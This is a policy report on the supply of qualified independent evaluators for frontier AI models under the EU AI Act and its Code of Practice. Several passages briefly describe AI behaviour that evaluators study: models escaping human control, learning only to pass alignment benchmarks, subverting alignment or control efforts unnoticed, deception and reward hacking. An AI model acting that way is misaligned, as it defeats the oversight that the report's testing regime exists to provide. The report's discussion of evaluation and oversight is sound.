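# Are there enough qualified evaluators to test frontier AI models under the EU AI Act?

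## What EU rules ask of frontier AI developers and outside testers

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates artificial intelligence in the European Union's market. Much of it concerns AI products, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers the models inside those products, and its strictest duties fall on the few companies that develop the most capable ones. Those companies must test their models for risks of large-scale harm. Several have also signed a voluntary Code of Practice, under which outside experts take part in the testing. The Code makes an exception for a company that searches for a qualified expert and finds none, so the supply of experts affects how much independent testing takes place.

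### Which models fall under the strictest rules

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products, from chatbots to AI agents. The Act singles out a smaller class called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risk as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that have a significant impact on the EU market.

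A model's capability is difficult to establish in advance, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A machine performing a billion billion of these a second would take about 116 days to reach that total.

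A provider, meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It may challenge the presumption at the same time by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument. It may also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, even if the model is below the threshold. These rules are in Articles 51 and 52, and their current text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The same rules apply to providers from any country, including American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

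It is unclear how many companies the 10^25 threshold will cover. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under them. Their statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from July 2025. They wrote that the threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but that estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it or add criteria based on capability. The Act as amended in July 2026 still contains the original figure.

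### The four duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1) places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
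- to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify who must carry out the evaluation, so a provider can use its own staff or outsiders. The Code makes outside testing the default, except when a model is no riskier than one already assessed or when a signatory searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one.

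The Code's legal status is therefore central to any question about evaluators. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary and says it adds no obligations to the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Thirteen independent experts led its drafting, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter covers only providers of models with systemic risk.

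Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written for use with EU law. Only compliance with such a standard gives a provider a formal presumption of conformity, so signing the Code does not provide a legal safe harbour. Signatories do gain a simpler relationship with the regulator, because the Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code.

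The Safety and Security chapter commits a signatory to identifying the systemic risks its model could pose before each release, analysing each one through model evaluations and other evidence, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable against criteria it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold the model back or add safeguards and then assess it again. It records its reasoning in a report to the AI Office. After release, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models no riskier than one already assessed are exempt from this requirement too.

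### Who has signed, and what the others must do

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The list does not break down the 21 by chapter. Companies that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model may treat the safety chapter as optional, so probably fewer than 21 signatories need outside evaluators.

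The Code has fewer signatories than in its first weeks, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the number at about 26. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The large developers that Euronews named, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were all still signatories in September 2026.

Meta announced before the first signatures that it would not sign the Code. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were on the list of signatories in September 2026. Providers that do not sign must still meet all the duties in Article 55. Under European Commission guidance (2025), these providers must report their measures to the AI Office and are expected to explain how the measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to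 their models. A non-signatory could in principle rely entirely on its own testers, but it would have to justify doing so to a regulator that uses the Code as its point of comparison.

### What evaluators test for, and who they are

The Code names four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk:** the model helps people to cause attacks or accidents with such materials, for example by lowering the expertise that an attacker needs.
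- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and analyse any they identify as systemic.

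A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The Code lists methods ranging from sets of questions with known answers to simulations and human uplift studies. An uplift study on biological risk might ask two groups of volunteers to plan the same laboratory work, one with access to the model and the other with only a search engine. The difference between their results is an estimate of how much the model adds to what a person could already do. To run such a study well, a team needs biologists who can design a realistic task without spreading dangerous knowledge, and AI specialists who can draw out the model's full ability.

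Scoring also requires judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes a choice OpenAI made when testing its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. The company counted refusals as successes, reasoning that the model was capable but unwilling. This reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability but sometimes overstates what the model can do. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but doubts that more evaluators would settle such questions, because outside experts still grade against standards that the developers set.

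Four kinds of outside organisation help test frontier AI models. Nonprofits include METR, a California research group that studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Companies include Irregular, which specialises in models' hacking abilities. University groups contribute test designs and specialists in fields such as virology. Government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

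Having a capable tester does not guarantee that a test takes place. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter praised the British institute for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. It relies on what developers choose to share. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give it access to the model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access inside a developer for an extended period.

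### Dates and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not impose fines under these rules, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office began enforcement (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

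Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including the three that the Code's drafters gave as examples, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model that came out in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, had to comply from release.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. As the law firm Cooley explains, the Omnibus extends deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a category based on a product's use rather than the power of its model. Those rules now start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus does not change the dates for general-purpose models or the four duties of Article 55(1), so frontier developers get no extra time to arrange evaluations.

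In its enforcement so far, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, how these affected the EU, and what the companies changed in response, according to press reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, call for full enforcement. They argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. Outside evaluators are one of the few sources of evidence that a provider does not produce itself.

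### Three meanings of scarcity

People who describe evaluators as scarce may have any of three shortages in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

There may be too few organisations able to test a frontier model for a given risk. The number can differ sharply between risks, since a team that is expert in cyberattacks may know nothing about pathogens. New entrants would ease the shortage, but they need time to build expertise and a record of work.

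There may instead be too little capacity in each organisation. Capacity is best measured in engagements, where an engagement is one evaluator's testing of one model for one systemic risk. A group with a dozen specialists can handle only a limited number of engagements at once, so when several developers release models within the same few weeks, even a fair number of organisations may have nobody free. More staff, more money or longer notice from developers would help in this case, even without new organisations.

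There may be too few organisations that meet the legal standard. The Code requires evaluators to be independent of the developer and adequately qualified, with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and sound information security. A well-staffed virology laboratory that had never tested an AI model would not qualify, nor would an experienced testing company that depended financially on the developer whose model it would test.

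## The main views on whether there are enough evaluators

Most people who write about outside testing of frontier models agree that few organisations can do it well, but they draw different conclusions. Microsoft has argued that the EU should therefore leave such testing optional, while researchers at policy institutes reply that making it mandatory would attract new evaluators. Hungary's government wants a European team of experts with the power to halt risky models. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluator METR, doubts that anyone yet has the methods to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

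The dispute goes back to the drafting of the Code. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called outside assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure in the process. Their paper appeared on 20 March 2025, soon after the third draft and at the start of the last round of changes. Some of the arguments below date from those weeks, so they respond to a draft rather than the text the Commission published in July.

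### The industry case for flexibility

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) names no author, but it entered the German Bundestag's lobby register in April 2025. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the federal economy ministry on 8 April, according to the register entry (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The paper therefore represents Microsoft's position, even if someone else drafted it.

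Microsoft argues partly on legal grounds, reading Recital 114 in the AI Act's preamble as letting providers choose between internal and external testing. On that reading, a Code that required external testing would go beyond the law.

The rest of the argument is practical. The science of AI evaluation is young, few outside experts can assess systemic risks at the level of the model, and nobody has yet settled how to tell whether an outside test is valid. Compulsory outside testing would therefore consume limited resources for managing risk without clear benefit, and the legal uncertainty might hold back innovation. Microsoft concluded that the Code should encourage outside assessment before release, and only when all of the following are true:

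- the model poses additional risks compared with existing models;
- the provider lacks the internal expertise to assess those risks;
- the provider can find qualified external assessors.

A developer with a large safety team would rarely meet the second condition, so under Microsoft's wording even a recommendation would seldom have applied to the best-resourced companies. The final Code, which Microsoft signed, does not include that condition. Its two exemptions from outside testing are similar to Microsoft's other two conditions.

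Microsoft also opposed fixed qualifications for evaluators. It argued that no standard exists for judging an assessor's readiness, and that setting norms too early might exclude people with unusual backgrounds. This position is in tension with the complaint about scarcity, because if the Code accepted a wider range of assessors, more people would qualify and fewer developers could say that they had found no one. Microsoft's preferred forms of outside help, including outside contributions to a company's own tests and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), would also need fewer specialists with deep access to a model.

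The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, gives a fuller account of the shortage in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published on 4 August, after the Code. The paper describes members' practices and does not address regulatory compliance, so it does not argue for what the EU should require, but it supports Microsoft's factual premise. The Forum writes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that experts who combine deep knowledge of a risk with skill in drawing out a model's abilities "remain scarce". Without technical standards, assessors also design their studies differently, which makes their results difficult to compare.

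The Forum distinguishes three uses of outside assessors, and they need different people:

- **Confirmation:** assessors check the developer's own work. They may re-run selected tests, examine whether a test measures what it claims to measure, or review the reasoning that leads from results to a decision about release.
- **Robustness:** assessors apply methods of their own, or attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would.
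- **Supplementation:** specialists, such as biosecurity experts, help the developer to design or run its internal tests.

The Forum mentions the scarcity of experts when it discusses assessors who apply their own methods. More people may be able to confirm a developer's results, since a statistician who could find a flaw in the scoring might be unable to design a new test of a model's skill with pathogens. However, the Forum notes that reviewers need deep expertise too, and that replication takes considerable time and computing power. It would also allocate outside effort by risk, since targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while one close to a threshold might benefit from independent methods as well.

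Critics of the industry position often question the companies' motives. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, a commentary for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters warned that the influence of large American technology companies could reduce the Code to a document that legitimises existing practice. He also found the role of external evaluations unclear in the draft. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the same companies of lobbying the Commission to weaken the Code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. These criticisms are a reason to examine the companies' claims closely, but they do not show that evaluators are plentiful. Soder and Oueslati, who argue for compulsory assessment, also describe the field as nascent.

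Their objection is harder to answer because it starts from the industry's premise that testing methods are immature. If they are, testers have wide discretion, and a tester with a stake in the result can use it in its own favour. Soder and Oueslati compare internal testing to companies setting and marking their own exam, and cite the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that profit distorts a company's judgement of itself. OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's refusals cautiously, but a company under commercial pressure could choose the opposite scoring rule.

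The industry replies that independence does not make a test good. The Forum notes that outside evaluators vary in quality and that internal teams know their own systems far better. It also says that staff could carry out an open-ended assessment if they were sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. On this view, preparing access for a weak evaluator takes a safety team's time away from its own testing. That loss is plausible, but neither Microsoft nor the Forum estimates its size or says how many evaluators it considers too few.

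### A firm duty to create supply

Soder works at interface, a European policy institute, and Oueslati at The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the open letter on enforcement. They accept that evaluators are scarce but regard the scarcity as something that regulation can change. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot reliably judge their own models, so someone independent has to take part.
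2. Few independent organisations exist, and founding one is a risky investment as long as every developer remains free to turn it away.
3. A default duty gives new organisations enough certainty to enter the market, after which capacity grows and prices fall.
4. The Code should therefore require outside assessment and exempt a provider only if a four-week search turns up no qualified assessor.

The exemption protects providers from an obligation they cannot meet when no qualified assessor is available, which answers Microsoft's practical concern. It also rewards new assessors for entering the market, because a provider loses the exemption as soon as one qualifies and is available. Under a voluntary system, that assessor would have to persuade each developer separately to hire it, after it had already paid for staff, secure facilities and test design.

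Soder and Oueslati do not expect demand alone to produce enough evaluators. They ask the AI Office to accredit evaluators so that developers feel safe giving them confidential information, and they want the EU and its member states to support the new market with grants and competitions. They also suggest that governments build or expand their own testing capacity, citing France's national institute for AI security as a model.

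Soder and Oueslati argue, contrary to Microsoft, that independent assessments would help innovation. They say Europe will gain more from using AI models in its industries than from building the largest ones. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model bears legal and reputational risk if the model causes problems, but lacks the bargaining power to demand proof of safety from a large developer. Independent assessments would provide that proof, at a cost Soder and Oueslati consider minimal beside the millions or billions that developers spend on training. They also expect assessments to benefit smaller model developers, who cannot hire in-house specialists in everything from cybersecurity to disinformation.

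The Future of Life Institute also wanted the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties, as it told the German lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes*, 2025).

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more ambitious plan for a private sector of evaluators in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Third-party auditors would rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Besides evaluating models, auditors would examine how the company uses its models internally, protects them from theft, and makes decisions about safety.

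Brundage and colleagues argue for a sector of commercial and nonprofit auditors, which would avoid dependence on either AI companies or governments. Other industries have learned from experience that companies should not assess themselves, and governments may lack the technical expertise, capacity and agility to guarantee high standards alone. Confidentiality is a manageable problem, they argue, because companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled conditions.

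The number of evaluators needed also depends on how much confidence an audit must justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe that confidence. Level 1, the best of current practice, is a time-limited audit of one system that relies heavily on information from the company. Level 2 adds more access to non-public information and looks at risks across the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Enough evaluators to cover every frontier developer at level 1 might be far too few at level 2, because each audit would take more people and more time.

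Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in auditor capacity among the conditions for their plan, and warn that auditing could degenerate into box-ticking. The same worry applies to a legal duty. If the rules set a high bar for evaluators, few will pass, providers will use the exemption, and the promised demand will not materialise. If the bar is low, there will be plenty of demand, but some of it will go to firms that cannot test a frontier model properly. There are also few customers, if the Code's drafters were right about the number of providers, and more money cannot quickly produce specialists such as virologists who also understand AI.

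Supporters have partial answers to this. Accreditation would let the AI Office raise its requirements for evaluators as the field matures, and assurance levels would make clear to readers what a modest audit cannot establish. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that organisations without enough expertise form consortia or subcontract, so a biosecurity laboratory and an AI testing company could qualify together when neither could alone. None of this proves the supporters' central claim, that requiring outside evaluation will increase the supply of evaluators. For that, Soder and Oueslati rely mainly on analogies with products for which EU law already requires outside checks, from online platforms to boilers.

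The two papers are not fully independent, since Soder co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with 47 others. Its co-authors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would have more work if auditing spread. Their interest is the opposite of Microsoft's and equally relevant to how one reads their forecasts.

### The case for public bodies

Some of the knowledge needed to test a model for the most serious risks belongs to governments. If a model gives detailed instructions for part of a nuclear or chemical weapon, an evaluator has to know whether they would work, and the people who know this best may be government scientists who cannot discuss it with a private company. The Frontier Model Forum partly agrees, writing that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in "highly specialized or classified areas", where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.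 This is an argument for public bodies to test for these risks themselves, or at least lead the work.

European advocates of a stronger public role have emphasized authority and independence more than secrets. In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper on AI regulation. Among other measures, it proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), a report for the Hungarian news site 444, the experts could join the work on a model while its developer was still building and testing it. They could assess its risks and slow or stop its development if they judged it dangerous.

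Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, defended the idea on 1 December 2026 as he arrived at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels. He argued that voluntary commitments by developers are not enough and that governments must take them over. He noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just proposed something similar, with independent experts taking part in development and testing. A company could end that kind of voluntary arrangement whenever it wanted, whereas a team with legal powers could stay against the company's wishes.

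The Commission's own advisers make a related argument about independence. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement issued on 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommend that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. This would mean more scientific expertise and evaluation infrastructure, and less strategic dependence. The advisers also want stronger testing for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

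This is limited support for public testing, because a private European company could supply the independent capacity the advisers call for, and a call for independent evaluations does not specify who should carry them out. Hungary's proposal is more specific about public authority, but Tanács's reported remarks do not give the team's size or the legal basis for its powers. Neither case includes the classified-knowledge argument, which gives the clearest reason to prefer a state body over a private one.

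Brundage and colleagues raise the main objection, that governments may be too slow or too short of expertise to keep up with frontier developers. A public team would also recruit from the same small pool as private evaluators and the developers. If it hired ten specialists away from nonprofits, Europe would gain a new institution without gaining capacity to test models. Hungary's plan is also harder to carry out because most frontier developers are American and develop their models outside the EU. Tanács's answer seems to be diplomatic. He wants the EU to act as a bloc and initiate an international agreement on the safe development of AI.

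The UK AI Security Institute has recruited from leading developers, which partly answers the concern about expertise by showing that a state body can compete for such people. The AI Office also has legal powers over developers that the British institute lacks. A public body could add to the total supply of evaluators if it employed government weapons scientists who would never have worked for a private evaluator. For biological and nuclear risks, this might matter more than any rise in commercial demand. But hacking skills are common in private companies, so the case for a state monopoly is weaker for cyber risks.

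### Better methods before more evaluators

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, disputes the assumption, behind much of this debate, that developers make claims a competent outsider could check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), she considers proposals for outside groups to audit companies' safety policies or verify promises to slow AI development. She thinks these roles are valuable but worries that the discussion puts "the cart before the horse".

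Her argument concerns loss of control, one of the Code's four specified risks. No one has a settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. It is also hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might begin to improve themselves and suddenly gain dangerous abilities.

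Another obstacle is that, in Cotra's view, the companies' own statements are too general and imprecise for auditors or anyone else to verify or disprove, and no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. Cotra concludes that the most urgent need is much more concrete evidence about loss-of-control risk and how well companies manage it. Cotra says companies should produce more of this evidence themselves, and outside groups should behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them.

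She also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can reach their own judgement. Competing companies would learn from each other's methods through such reports, which matters because they find it difficult to exchange detailed information in private, for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about safety standards, and readers could tell which evaluators are thorough and which are too friendly to the companies that engage them. Cotra admits that her own organisation, METR, falls short of this ideal. When it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

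Cotra does not discuss the EU or say whether there are enough evaluators, but her argument is relevant to the question. If existing tests for loss of control are weak, a fourth or fifth organisation running similar tests adds little assurance. Publication would let many more scientists examine a small number of investigations. It could also reduce the supply of evaluators, because the Code expects them to protect confidential information, and a group committed to Cotra's norm might turn down work that required it to keep too much of its evidence secret.

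A regulator could object that it cannot wait for the science, because the Code already requires signatories to assess loss of control before each release with whatever methods exist. More evaluators may also be the quickest way to get better methods. The Frontier Model Forum observes that confidence grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions using different methods, and that outsiders can uncover risks that internal teams missed. Scientific investigations also take time and expertise, and Cotra herself cites limited capacity as one reason evidence can never be fully transparent. Her programme might need at least as many specialists as conventional auditing.

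She would probably reply that outside groups would start work immediately, but on open questions about risk rather than on approving a company's safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. She expects that the world will eventually need shared technical standards and uniform enforcement, including across borders. Evidence gathered now would make those standards possible. If she is right, approving a safety case too early could do harm by suggesting that someone has measured a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure.

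Microsoft and Cotra make similar observations about immature methods but reach very different conclusions. Microsoft's paper argued for fewer fixed requirements, and also asked the drafters to drop a duty to report near-misses. Cotra argues that companies should disclose far more. It is less clear how far her doubts extend beyond loss of control. Testing for cyber offence has a longer history and more practitioners, although the Forum cautions that some popular hacking exercises may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out a real attack.

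### The facts in dispute

Values explain some of these disagreements, such as how far to trust companies or the state. Others depend on matters of fact:

- How many organisations could meet the Code's standard for evaluators today, and how does the number vary between biological, cyber, loss-of-control and manipulation risks?
- How many engagements will the Code require each year, once exempt models are left out?
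- Is supply limited mainly by a lack of paying customers, which a legal duty could remedy, or by a lack of specialists and access to models?
- When EU law has required outside checks in other fields, did competent assessors appear, and how long did it take?
- Would evaluators keep their independence if they relied on a handful of developers for their income or access?
- Can a European public body hire enough experts, and obtain enough classified knowledge, to test for the gravest risks itself?
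- Does a test for loss of control with current methods give a regulator useful information, or mainly false reassurance?
- If providers may go without an outside evaluator when a search fails, how often will they do so, and how hard will they have looked?

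## What an evaluator must show, and which organisations can show it

The number of qualified evaluators depends on the standard they have to meet. The Code of Practice sets that standard in a few lines, and in 2026 the AI Office began working out how to score organisations against it. At least nine organisations have a public record of testing frontier models before release, or have recently agreed to do so. They have more expertise in some of the Code's four risks than in others, and two of the nine are government bodies that companies cannot simply hire.

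### The standard in the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets three conditions for an adequately qualified evaluator:

1. It has significant domain expertise for the systemic risk, and is technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations.
2. It has appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place.
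3. It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to such information.

The experience requirement is the hardest for newcomers to meet, because developers decide who gets access to their models before release. However, the Code does not require the experience to come from unreleased models, so a university group that has published careful tests of released models could argue that it qualifies.

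The security requirement is looser. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and Appendix 3.5 does not ask for any particular certificate. Suitable security presumably depends on what the evaluator holds. A team that stores working instructions for making a pathogen needs stronger protection than one that sends questions to a model remotely.

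The confidentiality condition need not exclude groups that favour openness. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, asks developers to limit their non-disclosure agreements but accepts temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. An evaluator that follows the letter could still sign a reasonable confidentiality agreement.

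Appendix 3.4 describes the people who should do the work. A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, and the appendix gives three indicative qualifications:

- a doctorate relevant to the risk, or else recognised peer-reviewed publications or comparable experience in research or engineering;
- having designed or developed a model evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
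- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from work with directly transferable knowledge.

These qualifications apply to both a provider's own staff and outside teams, since Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators to follow the whole of Appendix 3. They are alternatives, and the word "indicative" suggests that other evidence could also count. A biologist with a doctorate and an engineer who has built a widely used test could form a team. The allowance for new fields matters most for loss of control, where few people have had long careers. The list should therefore exclude few capable people, which largely addresses Microsoft's concern that fixed qualifications would shut out those with unusual backgrounds. A provider must also ensure that the team has enough staff, but it may rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance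 that it does.

The glossary defines independence separately. An "independent external" evaluator is a natural or legal person with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. Contractual safeguards and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy must protect that freedom.

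Under this wording, an individual can qualify as well as an organisation. The wording rules out dependence but not every financial link, and it doesn't specify when a link becomes dependence. It also applies to one signatory at a time, so the same evaluator might be independent of Google and dependent on OpenAI. Because it doesn't mention competitors, a company that Anthropic controlled could be independent of OpenAI under the first part of the definition, although the company's conflict-of-interest policy ought to address the problem.

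### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The AI Office supervises providers' compliance, so its reading of "adequately qualified" matters more than anyone's except a court's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June with a deadline of 21 June, invited experts to an online AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence that evaluators should have when a provider engages them. The AI Office wanted people with experience of high-quality evaluations, a strong record of writing on the governance of systemic-risk testing, or both.

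Experts from 19 of the 20 selected organisations attended the meeting on 15 July. The European Commission published its account, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on 21 October along with a written report. The account describes the goal as a system, or parts of one, for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The qualification criteria cover domain expertise and the skills needed to evaluate systemic risk, and the independence criteria cover freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

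"Influence" is broader than the Code's "dependence". A developer that pays a tenth of an evaluator's income may have some influence over it, even if the evaluator could survive without that income. If the AI Office scores influence strictly, it could disqualify organisations that the Code's definition would let through. The difference may only be loose wording in a short summary, but participants did suggest criteria for scoring financial and management independence and asked for clarifications of the scoring system.

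The European Commission reports that the proposal was well received but also raised questions and concerns, which the AI Office answered at the workshop and in the written report. The Commission describes the report as the AI Office's current view, which may change as the field develops. The scoring proposal therefore indicates how the regulator is likely to judge evaluators, but does not amend the Code.

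Under Appendix 3.5 an evaluator either is adequately qualified or is not, so the AI Office will need some kind of pass mark for evaluators' scores. How high the mark is will affect how often providers can use the failure-to-appoint exception. A single average score would fit the Code's text badly, because it would let strong expertise make up for weak independence, and the Code requires both.

The proposal covers only evaluators whom providers engage. The June call excluded the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office, and the experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model under Article 92. An organisation could qualify for one of these roles but not the others.

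Embedded evaluators may have to meet further requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, treats the July criteria as a baseline and asks what else embedded evaluators should have to show. It also asks whether there should be public tiers of evaluators, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should do the grading. Tiers could help a new organisation by giving it a recognised level to start from, but they could also concentrate work in a few groups if every developer wants a top-tier evaluator.

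Another question in the call is how to take account of work that evaluators cannot make public. An evaluator's best evidence of experience may be a confidential report that only it and the developer have read. If the AI Office scores only public work, it will favour organisations that publish a lot over those that have mainly worked under contract. Developers could confirm confidential work privately, but evaluators would then depend on their clients for references.

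### Organisations that have tested unreleased models

The workshops give a rough idea of the size of the field. More than 70 organisations took part in the AI Office's first workshop for evaluators in December 2024, according to the European Commission. That figure overstates the number of qualified evaluators, because attending did not require a record of testing frontier models. The 20 organisations at the July 2026 workshop were selected from applicants, but a prominent white paper could be enough to get in, and some good evaluators may have missed the nine-day application window.

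A stricter test is whether an organisation has examined a frontier model before its release. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes such work by seven outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, FAR.AI, Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Two more joined them in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outsiders to work inside the company. Their tasks differ:

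- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the team as six people, working for four months.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which let METR set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
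- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the work will start in early December and include at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will use its software to analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

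The pilots do not yet give evaluators the employee-like access that defines embedded evaluation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers criticised the programme for falling far short of what the company promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots still show that OpenAI considers these four groups able to work with its unreleased models and confidential records, which is relevant to a count of evaluators.

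The table lists the nine organisations and the risks for which each has a public record or has agreed to test. It may therefore leave out some risks covered by organisations that do most of their work in confidence.

| Organisation | Base | Legal form and funding | Code risks covered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
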